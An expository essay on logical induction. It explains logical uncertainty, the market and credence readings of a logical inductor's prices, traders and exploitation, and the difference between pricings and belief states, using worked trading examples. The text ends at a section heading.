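# Prices and Probabilities in Logical Induction

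## What is logical uncertainty, and what does logical induction do about it?

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how to hold and revise degrees of confidence in mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced it in 2016. Their method gives every sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1 and revises the numbers day by day, while a slow procedure produces proofs in the background. One can read the numbers as prices in a betting market or as a reasoner's degrees of belief.

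Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, which more thinking could remove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from uncertainty due to missing observations, using the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. Few people know this digit offhand, though a short computer program could calculate it. An observer who knows what algorithm a computer runs may still be unable to predict its output if she has not seen the input, which perhaps came from a coin toss. She cannot work out how the coin fell by thinking, so she has to look. But if the computer simply reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, she is unsure only because she has not done the calculation.

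Often, working out an answer takes more computation than anyone can do. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π, which nobody has the computing power to reach. Most of us, Yuan observes, would give each of the ten candidates a probability of about 1/10. Yet the digit is fixed, and when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that π is normal in base 10, which would imply that the ten digits turn up equally often in the long run. Mathematicians make such estimates all the time. A large number N is either prime or not, but before any divisibility tests, a reasonable probability that it is prime is about 1/ln N, by the prime number theorem. For a number of a thousand digits, that is roughly 1 in 2,300.

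### Why probability theory has no room for it

The laws of probability rule out the 1/10, even though it looks sensible. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B holds in every case in which A holds. Let A be "1+1=2", which has probability 1, and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If B is true, arithmetic proves it, and so also proves "if A then B", which means B must have probability 1. If B is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1 and B probability 0. The reasoner must therefore be as certain of every theorem, however long its proof, as of 1+1=2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

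Philosophers call the property of knowing every consequence of what one knows logical omniscience, and the problem also arises outside probability theory. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Jaakko Hintikka with first identifying it, in his 1962 book on epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Halpern, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, traces it to the usual semantics, in which an agent knows whatever holds in all the worlds she considers possible. Since those worlds all obey logic, she knows every tautology and every consequence of her knowledge. Hacking took up the practical side in 1967, starting from a difficulty raised by the statistician Leonard Savage. To comply with probability theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

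Nobody can build something that attains the ideal of omniscience about arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable function both gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) and adds the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences as the laws of probability require. Roughly, their argument starts by supposing that such a function exists. Go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one, accepting either the sentence or its negation, so that the joint probability of everything accepted so far stays positive. At least one choice always allows this, because the two joint probabilities add up to a positive number, and a computation can find one that does. This produces a computable list of sentences that includes all the theorems, never contradicts itself and decides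 every question in arithmetic. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no such list exists.

So a computable reasoner has to break the laws of probability somewhere, and the question is how to break them well. One proposal, which Garrabrant and colleagues find in Hacking's article and in later work by Paul Christiano, is to suspend the law Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) until somebody has proved that A implies B. This specifies when the constraint starts to apply, but not what probability B should have before then, when one wants a number. Another proposal is to begin with computable probabilities that are somewhat inconsistent and update them by Bayes' theorem on each new proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this works badly. No computable distribution agrees with all the consequences of a rich theory, so the starting point contains no correct hypothesis, and the beliefs swing wildly as proofs come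 in instead of approaching reasonable estimates.

### Proofs, worlds and valuations

A better answer needs an exact description of partial knowledge. That description starts with a formal language, which is a fixed set of symbols with a grammar. The language's sentences are the complete statements that the grammar allows. Some sentences are atomic, and the others combine atomic ones using the Boolean connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". A theory, such as Peano arithmetic, is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them.

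The proofs come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that publishes a finite list of proved sentences each day, D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>, D<sub>3</sub> and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. One can also imagine a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is a "rather barren notion" of deduction, since nothing in the definition makes the process look for interesting theorems or publish them in a sensible order. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), identifies the theory with everything that the process ever publishes.

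A valuation is any function from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1. A world is a valuation that uses only 0 and 1, so it assigns true or false to every sentence, whether or not the assignment is consistent. Logicians usually reserve the word "world" for consistent assignments. The definition here is broader because it takes work to discover that an assignment is inconsistent, and a reasoner who could immediately rule out every inconsistent one would be logically omniscient. A reasoner without that ability can still use truth tables to check a finite part of a world against a finite list of theorems. A plausible world on day n is therefore one that respects the Boolean connectives and makes every sentence in D<sub>n</sub> true.

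Suppose a language has two atomic sentences, A and B, and the process has so far published only one theorem, "A or B".

| World | A | B | A or B | Plausible before the theorem | Plausible after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes | yes |
| 2 | true | false | true | yes | yes |
| 3 | false | true | true | yes | yes |
| 4 | false | false | false | yes | no |
| 5 | true | true | false | no | no |

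World 5 was never plausible, because it violates the meaning of "or", as do many other worlds. World 4 was plausible until the theorem appeared. The three remaining worlds assign different truth values to A and to B.

A world can be plausible even though the theory rules it out. Suppose the theory refutes A, but the shortest refutation is a million characters long. In the standard example, worlds 1 and 2 then stay plausible until day 1,000,000, when "not A" joins the list. Only world 3 remains plausible after that, which settles B as well, whether or not B itself has appeared. Sentences that begin "for every number x" cause a further delay because the framework treats them as atomic. A world that makes "every number has property F" true and "7 has property F" false stays plausible until the lists contain enough of the logic of "every" to rule it out.

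A valuation that assigns numbers between 0 and 1 can also agree or conflict with the theorem. Suppose worlds 1, 2 and 3 have weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and each sentence gets the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Then A gets 0.6, B gets 0.7 and "A or B" gets 1. A second valuation gives A and B 0.4 each and "A or B" 1. No choice of weights produces this valuation, because at least one of A and B is true in every surviving world, so their numbers must add up to at least 1, and here they add up to 0.8. If the theory had nothing further to prove about A and B, the first valuation would be coherent, meaning that it equals the probabilities given by some probability measure over the consistent worlds, and the second would not. A reasoner who must assign numbers before the proofs are found does not know which worlds will turn out to be consistent, so she cannot just distribute weight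 over those worlds.

### What the 2016 paper offers

Garrabrant and colleagues drew on several older lines of work. Haim Gaifman formalized coherence for sentences of logic in 1964. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the same year, provided the model of a procedure that does as well as any in a large class of competitors. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used betting markets to design a learning algorithm in 2012. The 2016 paper collects 17 properties from the literature that people had wanted in a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. The method satisfies the first twelve, though its designers aimed at only two of them, that it be computable and that nobody be able to exploit its bets in practice. The other ten follow as theorems. No method could have all 17. For instance, Gaifman wanted a reasoner's belief in a universal claim to approach certainty as she sees all its instances,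 but no reasoner can do this while being both computable and coherent in the limit.

Logical induction offers a computable procedure that takes any deductive process as input and assigns a number to every sentence on every day, often anticipating the proofs. A sequence of daily numbers is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader, roughly a betting strategy that runs in polynomial time, can make unlimited gains at limited risk by betting against it. For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory cannot prove this in general. The theory can prove it for each particular n by running the program on n, though this may take until some far later day f(n). The sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still quick to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any such easily generated sequence of theorems, the number a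 logical inductor gives to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however fast f(n) grows. They compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who begins to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Logical induction's achievement is that it can assign high probability to theorems before their proofs appear. Getting provable sentences right in the limit is trivial, because a reasoner can keep every sentence at probability 0 until its proof appears and then raise it to 1. That reasoner eventually assigns 1 to every theorem, but only after the theorem has been proved.

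The guarantee applies only to the tail of an infinite sequence. It sets no day by which the probabilities become good, so it does not cover any one sentence on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the convergence bounds are poor and call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Mercier and colleagues consider probability functions that can be computed only in the limit useless to finite beings, because we cannot tell at any finite stage how close we are. They do not discuss logical induction, but a logical inductor's limiting values are of exactly this kind, so the case for it has to rest on how its probabilities behave at finite stages.

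It is less clear whether logical induction captures what mathematicians do. In the discussion below Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield objected that a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture comes largely from analogy with established results, and that the theory seemed to explain little about this. Benson-Tilsen replied that if an efficient method generates two sequences of hard sentences, and the nth members of the two are usually true or false together, a logical inductor will learn the connection and use it. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies come as two matched sequences. That seems right. The theory describes how a reasoner with limited computing power ought to treat patterns that someone can state and exploit, and it doesn't address the psychology of hunches.

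### One number, two readings

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang published a bound on the gaps between primes in 2014, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture, and they ask how much one should raise it. Suppose that on some day the deductive process has published neither a proof nor a refutation, and a logical inductor assigns the conjecture 0.75.

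On the market reading, 0.75 is today's price in dollars for a share in the conjecture, and anyone can buy or sell at that price. A share is worth $1 if the conjecture is true and nothing if it is false, so a buyer will either gain 25 cents or lose 75 cents, and the reverse holds for a seller.

On the credence reading, the same 0.75 is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The reasoner thinks the conjecture is 75% likely to be true, whether or not she owns a share or wants one.

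Papers on logical induction use the same numbers as both prices and probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the values as prices, probabilities or truth values depending on the context, and use the term "pricing" for the first use and "belief state" for the second. In their 2017 paper, the number is both a subjective credence and a stance on which bets are worth taking, as in the classical arguments that incoherent beliefs expose a person to sure losses. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, introduces the numbers as prices of "sentence stocks" and two sentences later describes an agent using them to update its confidence about what another program will do.

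If a new theorem about prime gaps moves the number from 0.75 to 0.80, a trader who bought a share yesterday can sell it at a profit of five cents, and the same change makes the reasoner five percentage points more confident. The reasoner can change her mind on her own, but the trader can only make that profit if someone else is obliged to deal at the stated price.

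## What does it mean to read the numbers as prices?

Reading the numbers as prices requires someone who must trade at them, so Garrabrant and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a market maker who posts a list of prices each day. She accepts orders of any size for any share, charges no fee, buys and sells at the same price, and cannot change the day's prices in response to a large order. No real dealer would accept these terms, because a single customer who knew more than she did could ruin her. Whether the market maker avoids ruin depends on the prices she posts and on what her customers can do, both of which the theory defines exactly.

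### Shares, orders and cash

A share in a sentence is worth $1 in worlds where the sentence is true and nothing in worlds where it is false. Traders can buy and sell fractions of a share. They can also sell shares they do not own, and then owe whatever those shares are worth.

A market order is a linear combination of sentences, which means a sum of sentences each multiplied by a number. The order 3A − 2B means "buy three shares of A and sell two of B". If A costs 40 cents and B costs 30 cents on day 7, the trader pays $1.20 for the A shares and receives 60 cents for the B shares, so she spends 60 cents net. A cash term records this amount, making the complete trade −0.60 + 3A − 2B.

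A trade is valued by replacing each sentence in it with a number. With the prices of day 7, the result is −0.60 + 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. Every trade is worth exactly zero at the day's prices, whatever they are, because the cash term is minus the cost of the shares at those prices. Regrouping the trade as 3(A − 0.40) − 2(B − 0.30) shows this, since each bracket is zero when the price replaces the share. The trader has swapped cash for shares of equal value at today's prices, and she could reverse the swap at once and get her money back. She gains or loses only when her shares are valued using something other than today's prices, such as tomorrow's prices or a world.

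Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader who knows some arithmetic and thinks that Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is overpriced. She places this order:

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | $0.90 | buy 4 | −$3.60 |
| 1+1≠2 | $0.05 | sell 3 | +$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | sell 1 | +$0.98 |
| Total | | | −$2.47 |

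Suppose that the deductive process has already published "1+1=2" but has settled nothing about Goldbach's conjecture. Every plausible world then makes "1+1=2" true and its negation false, and some of these worlds make the conjecture true while others make it false. Here is what the holding is worth in each case:

| Plausible world | Four shares of "1+1=2" | Three owed of "1+1≠2" | One owed of Goldbach | Cash | Net worth |
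|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldbach true | $4 | $0 | −$1 | −$2.47 | $0.53 |
| Goldbach false | $4 | $0 | $0 | −$2.47 | $1.53 |

The trader makes a profit whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or false. Her two arithmetical trades earn 55 cents in either case, because she gains 10 cents on each of the four shares she bought and 15 cents in total from selling three worthless shares. She loses 2 cents on her sale of Goldbach's conjecture if it is true and gains 98 cents if it is false.

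On an earlier day, the same order would have been risky. Until the lists contain "1+1=2", or something that implies it by Boolean logic, "1+1=2" is false in some plausible worlds. If Goldbach's conjecture is true in such a world, the holding is worth −3 − 1 − 2.47, a loss of $6.47. So the value of a holding depends on the world, and the range of values to consider shrinks as more theorems appear on the lists.

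A trader could also have profited from this price list without knowing any arithmetic. "1+1≠2" is the negation of "1+1=2", and one share of each costs 95 cents in total. In every world where exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, the pair is worth exactly $1, so anyone who buys it gains 5 cents without needing to know which sentence is true.

### Letting the quantities depend on the prices

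So far the quantities have been fixed numbers. A trading strategy for day n looks like an order, except that each quantity is a function of the prices up to and including day n. Write P<sub>n</sub>(A) for the price of A on day n. A strategy then has the form

T<sub>n</sub> = q<sub>1</sub> · (A<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>1</sub>)) + … + q<sub>k</sub> · (A<sub>k</sub> − P<sub>n</sub>(A<sub>k</sub>)),

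where q<sub>1</sub>, …, q<sub>k</sub> are the functions that determine how many shares to buy. One such function is max(0, P<sub>6</sub>(A) − P<sub>7</sub>(B)), which a strategy can use from day 7 onwards. If A cost 50 cents on day 6 and B cost 20 cents on day 7, it gives 0.3 of a share. If A was the cheaper of the two, it gives zero. The brackets are the same as before, so a strategy is also worth exactly zero at the day's own prices.

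A strategy for day 5 might compare the prices of A and "not not A". For each dollar of difference, it buys one share of the cheaper sentence and sells one share of the more expensive one, with fractions allowed. Suppose A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 50 cents. The strategy buys a tenth of a share of A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 5 cents. Since both sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, the shares cancel and the trader keeps 1 cent. In general, a gap of d dollars earns d² dollars, so the order and the profit both shrink to zero as the gap closes.

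The quantities a trader buys or sells must depend continuously on the prices. This condition ensures that a market maker who knows the traders' strategies can always find prices at which she has almost nothing to lose. A trader therefore cannot jump from buying a full share just below 40 cents to buying nothing at 40 cents. She has to increase her purchase gradually as the price falls, perhaps from nothing at 40 cents to a full share at 39. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to seeing the prices with only finite precision.

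"Logical Induction" also restricts the functions to those built from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and taking reciprocals of numbers that are at least 1. A program can list all of these functions, though no program could list all continuous functions, and they are varied enough to detect many kinds of mispricing.

A trader is a sequence of such strategies, one for each day. It is like a person who spends some time each morning writing instructions, then hands them to a clerk who fills in the prices and carries out the order. Any limit on the trader's time applies to writing the instructions, not to computing the prices, which may take far longer.

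### What counts as exploitation

Adding up a trader's first n trades gives her net holding, which consists of some cash, possibly negative, and some shares, owned or owed. An early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues spells out what this is worth in a world W:

worth after day n = the sum, over all days i ≤ n and all sentences A, of T<sub>i</sub>(A) × (W(A) − P<sub>i</sub>(A)).

Here T<sub>i</sub>(A) is the number of shares of A that the trader buys on day i, negative if she sells, and W(A) is 1 if A is true in W and 0 if it is false. A share of A bought at 25 cents adds 75 cents in worlds where A is true and subtracts 25 cents in worlds where it is false. If she later sells the share at 35 cents, the sale subtracts 65 cents where A is true and adds 35 cents where it is false. She gains 10 cents in either case, so the formula also covers profits from resale.

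The definition of exploitation consults every plausible world. On each day, each world that is plausible on that day yields a figure for the trader's net worth. Collect the figures from all days into a single set:

{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. It is bounded below if there is some fixed limit, whether $5 or $5 million, that her debt never exceeds in any world on a day when that world is plausible. It is not bounded above if, for every sum, her net worth is higher than that sum in some plausible world on some day. One world is enough for each sum, and different sums can involve different worlds, so a trader can exploit a market through shares that never pay out.

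The simplest example is a market that keeps "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, with a trader who buys one share a day. Suppose the sentence first appears on the deductive process's list on day 10, and until then it is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares, which are worth $9 in some worlds and nothing in others, so her net worth is either $4.50 or −$4.50. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, a gain of 50 cents a share. Her net worth is therefore $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. She exploits the market because her net worth never falls below −$4.50 in any plausible world and grows without limit.

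If the price had instead risen to $1 on day 10 and stayed there, her net worth would have stopped at $4.50. She would have profited at the market maker's expense but not exploited the market.

The lower bound excludes a kind of trader who looks successful. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one who buys ten shares of a sentence when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then repeats this with a hundred shares, then a thousand, and so on. Suppose the price swings between 40 and 60 cents forever and the sentence stays unsettled. The first three rounds earn $2, $20 and $200. But before each sale the trader holds shares that might be worthless. In the worlds where the sentence is false, her net worth just before the three sales is −$4, −$38 and −$378. Her net worth in those worlds has no lower bound, so she does not count as exploiting the market, even though she profits from every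 round.

A more cautious trader, who never holds more than one share, does exploit the market. She gains 20 cents each round and is never down more than 40 cents. The market in this example therefore has a flaw, but only a trader with a budget can reveal it.

### The criterion and the theorem

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Levine's terms bounded risk and unbounded profit refer to the lower and upper ends of the set of plausible net worths, so the profit may be unrealized.

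The criterion already excludes the reasoner who keeps every sentence at 0 until its proof appears and then raises it to 1. The slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can prove this only for one input at a time. Suppose that on each day n, a trader buys one share in the sentence that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Writing down the sentence is quick, so the trader is efficiently computable. If the proof has not yet appeared, she pays nothing, and if it has, she pays $1 for a share worth $1, so her net worth never falls below zero. Because the proofs lag further and further behind, she picks up an unlimited number of free shares, each of which eventually becomes worth $1 in every plausible world. She therefore exploits the market, so this reasoner's numbers are not a logical inductor.

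Garrabrant and colleagues prove, as their central theorem, that every deductive process has a computable sequence of belief states that satisfies the criterion. Any theory whose axioms a program can list, including Peano arithmetic, therefore has a computable logical inductor. Their proof gives an explicit algorithm that sets each day's prices in response to a growing collection of traders. The result is far from obvious, because one sequence of price lists has to withstand infinitely many traders, including traders designed with that sequence in mind. It helps that the time limit applies only to the traders, so the market has to be computable but can take any amount of time to compute its prices.

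### What a logical inductor may still get wrong

A trader can make a guaranteed profit against a logical inductor on a given day. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is 90 cents on one day after its publication. A trader who buys a million shares that day gains $100,000 in every world that remains plausible. The criterion allows this because $100,000 is finite. Orders can be any size, so a trader who buys a billion shares gains $100 million, and for any finite sum, some trader gains more. The criterion limits the gains of each trader whose risk is bounded, but no single limit covers every such trader.

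Traders can, however, exploit an error that persists, even if it shrinks toward zero. Suppose that from its publication onwards, "1+1=2" has a price of 1 − 1/n dollars on day n, which tends to $1. A trader who buys one share a day gains 1/n dollars on day n, and the sum of these gains grows without limit, though very slowly. A price of 1 − 1/n² would keep that trader's total gain below $2, but a trader who buys n² shares on day n would still make $1 every day. So once a theorem is on the list, its price has to approach $1 extremely fast.

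Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. One can therefore set every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, even though anyone could then collect unlimited free shares in proven theorems that day. This is why the theory guarantees nothing about the price of one sentence on one day. The criterion protects the imagined market maker from endless losses to any one customer of the specified kind, but not from an enormous loss on a single day.

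The criterion also doesn't protect the market from traders with more computing time. The early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues considers the digits of π at the positions A(n, n), where A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that A(4, 4) already has far too many digits to write out. The sentence "the digit at position A(n, n) is a 7" is easy to generate but infeasible to check. Suppose the market prices each such sentence at 10 cents until somebody proves or refutes it. A trader with unlimited time could compute the digits and buy one share at a time, only in true sentences, waiting for each to be proved before buying the next. She would never risk more than 10 cents, and she would make 90 cents on every share. As long as sevens keep turning up at these positions, her gains have no limit. The market can still be a logical inductor, provided that no polynomial-time trader can find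 a profitable pattern in the same sentences.

The time limit also restricts what a trader knows about the proofs. She isn't given the deductive process's list for the day, so to find out whether a sentence has been settled, she has to run the process herself for as many steps as her time allows. She may learn of a proof long after it is published. Many of the traders in the 2016 paper's proofs have this limitation. They track which of their shares might still be unsettled and stop buying when they hold too many of these, which delays their trades but keeps their losses bounded.

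### Why polynomial time?

The choice of polynomial time is a convention. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt it because polynomial-time procedures can be combined, for example by using one as a step in another, and still run in polynomial time. This makes it easier to build the traders that the proofs require. But they say that their framework is "not wedded to this definition", and in the 2017 paper they call it "not crucial". If only traders that run in linear time, or in time proportional to n², were admitted, the same construction would produce what they call "dumber" inductors, which run faster but lack some of the guarantees.

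The form of the trader can also vary. One could require the quantities traded to be piecewise linear functions of the prices, or allow a larger class of functions than the standard one. One could also hide the prices from the traders and let them sample truth values instead, with each sentence coming up true with probability equal to its price. The method still needs a way to list the traders and the theorems.

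The choice of which traders to permit still affects what the prices mean. A pattern among sentences has to show up in the prices only if some permitted trader could otherwise make unlimited money from it at limited risk. Permitting slower traders means that the prices have to reflect more patterns and take longer to compute.

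## Are a pricing and a belief state the same mathematical object?

*Logical Induction* defines a pricing (the market maker's price list) and a belief state (the reasoner's list of beliefs) separately. Both are valuations, and their definitions differ in only one mathematical condition.

| Term | What it is mathematically | How to read the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | any function from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 | left open |
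| Pricing | a computable valuation whose values are all rational | prices of shares |
| Market | a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day | prices that change from day to day |
| Belief state | a computable valuation with rational values that is 0 on all but finitely many sentences | probabilities |
| Computable belief sequence | a computable sequence of belief states | a reasoner's explicit beliefs as she refines them |

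"Computable" means that some program takes any sentence and returns its number as an exact fraction. For a market, a single program must do this for every day. A function has finite support if it is 0 on all but finitely many inputs.

Every belief state is therefore a pricing, but not every pricing is a belief state, because a pricing can assign 1/2 to all of the infinitely many sentences in the language. The valuation that assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one is not a pricing, because no program can compute it.

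Otherwise, pricings and belief states differ only in interpretation. Calling the numbers "prices" or "probabilities" affects how the reader thinks of them, but no proof depends on the choice of word. Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation for any sequence of valuations, so a trader can exploit a sequence of belief states in the same sense as a sequence of price lists.

A world is also a valuation, with numbers that represent truth values, so *Logical Induction* can use a single operation for several purposes. The earlier trade −0.60 + 3A − 2B is worth $0 at the day's prices. In a world where A is true and B is false, replacing A with 1 and B with 0 gives $2.40, which is the trader's gain in that world.

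In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues use the word "pricing" for both objects. They interpret a pricing's values as probabilities and picture it as a list of sentences, each with a number, where any sentence not on the list gets 0. Their formal definition does not require the list to be finite.

### Why the reasoner writes her beliefs out

The longer paper gives a philosophical reason for finite lists. Garrabrant and colleagues want to separate what a reasoner already knows from what she could work out with more computation, so they require her to write her beliefs down. For example, most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, but they have to stop and count if the sum has a few dozen ones.

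*Logical Induction* describes a reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. On day n she works on column n. Once she notices that sentences of a certain kind are true exactly when the number of ones is even, she can program her computer to enter a 1 for as many of the true sentences as it can reach that day. If she finds a new bound on the gaps between primes, she can revise her number for the twin prime conjecture in the next column.

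A pricing can contain answers that nobody has worked out. For example, a pricing for day 1 could give 1 to every true sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" and 0 to every false one. It satisfies the definition because a short program can compute it, even though it covers the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit. Treating this pricing as what somebody believes on her first day would bring back logical omniscience, at least about π. A belief state can contain correct answers for a million or a billion digits, but its list of answers must be finite.

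The definition doesn't limit how long the list is or how much work goes into it. A "day" is only a position in the sequence, so the reasoner may need centuries to compute the list for one day.

### What finite support costs

The logical inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is a computable belief sequence, but their theorems about how logical inductors behave cover markets in general. One can cut any logical inductor down to finite lists of nonzero prices and still have a logical inductor, so a market with infinitely many nonzero prices a day can't resist traders in a way that no sequence of finite lists can. Their paper does not contain this argument, but it can be built from their definitions.

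Let P<sub>n</sub> be the prices of a logical inductor on day n, and let Q<sub>n</sub> equal P<sub>n</sub> on sentences with at most 2<sup>n</sup> symbols and 0 on longer ones. The alphabet is finite, so there are only finitely many sentences that short, and Q<sub>n</sub> has finite support. A program can list these sentences and compute the price of each, so the Q<sub>n</sub> form a computable belief sequence.

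Suppose that some polynomial-time trader exploits the cut market. Writing a symbol takes at least one step, so the trader's sentences cannot be longer than its running time. If it has n<sup>3</sup> steps on day n, then from day 10 onwards it has fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and every sentence it mentions is short enough to have kept its price for that day. A larger polynomial only delays this, because 2<sup>n</sup> outgrows every polynomial. Let N be a day from which this holds for the trader.

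She may still use old prices. On day 20 she has 8,000 steps, enough to mention a sentence of 5,000 symbols and base an order on its price on day 12. The cut market gave that sentence a price of 0 on day 12, because 5,000 is more than 2<sup>12</sup>, which is 4,096. The original market may have priced it at 30 cents. With the same instructions, she might buy a different number of shares in the original market.

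A second trader can avoid this by editing the instructions to replace the day-i price of any sentence with more than 2<sup>i</sup> symbols with the constant 0. The editing takes polynomial time because it only requires measuring each sentence and comparing two numbers. The result is still a legal strategy, since the rules allow rational constants and the quantities still depend continuously on the remaining prices. In the original market, the second trader buys and sells exactly as many shares as the first trader does in the cut market.

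The two traders trade the same shares, so only their cash can differ. From day N onwards they also pay the same prices. On earlier days the first trader may have traded long sentences at a price of 0 while the second traded them at some other price. The resulting difference in cash is the same in every world and does not change after day N − 1. The deductive process has not changed, so the plausible worlds are the same too. If the first trader's plausible net worth is bounded below but not above, so is the second's, and the second trader would exploit the original market. That is impossible because the original market is a logical inductor, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the cut market.

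The cutoff has to grow faster than every polynomial. If the belief state on day n priced only sentences of at most n<sup>5</sup> symbols, a trader with n<sup>6</sup> steps could write "A or not A or A or A …" until the sentence was too long to have a price. She would get a share for nothing every day, and each would be worth $1 in every plausible world.

Cutting can also turn a market that is not a logical inductor into one that is. One example starts with a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic that consists of belief states. For each n, Gödel's technique of self-reference gives a sentence L<sub>n</sub> that is true exactly if its own price on day n in this inductor is below 50 cents. The example then changes only the prices for day 1, setting the price of each L<sub>n</sub> to $1 if it is true and $0 if it is false. These new prices are computable because the inductor is. Traders on later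 days can use them to look up whether each L<sub>n</sub> is true.

On a later day n, a trader looks up what L<sub>n</sub> cost on day 1. If it cost $1, the sentence is true and its price today is below 50 cents, so she buys a share. If it cost nothing, the sentence is false and its price today is at least 50 cents, so she sells one. Either way, she gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process has settled the sentence. If she waits for that before trading again, she never risks more than 50 cents, and her total gains grow without limit. The altered market is therefore not a logical inductor, although it differs from one on only a single day. Cutting each day's prices to finitely many sentences leaves only finitely many of the day-1 prices she relies on, and makes the market a logical inductor again.

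This example limits the theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues that changing prices on finitely many days never changes whether a market is a logical inductor. Their proof writes the old prices into a trader's program as finitely many constants. This works for belief states, but a program that must run quickly cannot contain an infinite answer sheet. The theorem therefore holds for computable belief sequences but needs an extra condition for markets in general. Setting every price to zero on day 23 is still harmless, because the trader then needs only the constant 0.

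### When prices match a probability distribution

Finite support concerns how many sentences have a nonzero number. Whether those numbers are consistent with one another is a separate question, and it connects prices and probabilities much more closely. The connection goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability in 1937 with an argument about bets.

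When finitely many sentences each have a price, a portfolio specifies how many shares of each to buy, with negative numbers for sales. The prices are a weighted average of the plausible worlds if and only if no portfolio makes a gain in every one of those worlds. "Weighted average" means that the plausible worlds can be given nonnegative weights that add up to 1, with each sentence's price equal to the total weight of the worlds where it is true. These weights are a probability distribution. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint about testing the consistency of language models' credences, states a version of this theorem and credits it to earlier work.

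Suppose the deductive process has published "not both A and B". Three combinations of truth values for A, B and "A or B" remain plausible. The last row of the table shows the combination the theorem excludes.

| World | A | B | A or B | Weights for prices 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 | Weights for prices 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only A true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| only B true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
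| neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| both true (excluded) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose A and B are never both true in a plausible world, and a share of A costs 60 cents, a share of B 50 cents and a share of "A or B" 90 cents. A trader sells one share each of A and B for a total of $1.10 and buys one share of "A or B", which leaves her with 20 cents. If either A or B is true, she owes $1 on the share she sold and receives $1 from "A or B". If neither is true, all three shares are worthless. She keeps the 20 cents in every plausible world.

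At prices of 50, 40 and 90 cents, the same trade earns nothing. These prices match a distribution that gives the three remaining worlds weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so by the theorem, no other portfolio on these sentences can guarantee a gain.

Before the process published "not both A and B", the first set of prices also allowed no sure gain. It matches the weights in the last column, which include 0.2 for the world where both sentences are true. In that world the trader would have owed $2 and received $1, so with her 20 cents in cash she would have lost 80 cents overall. A set of prices can therefore allow a sure gain today that it didn't allow yesterday, even if no price has changed.

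### The proof

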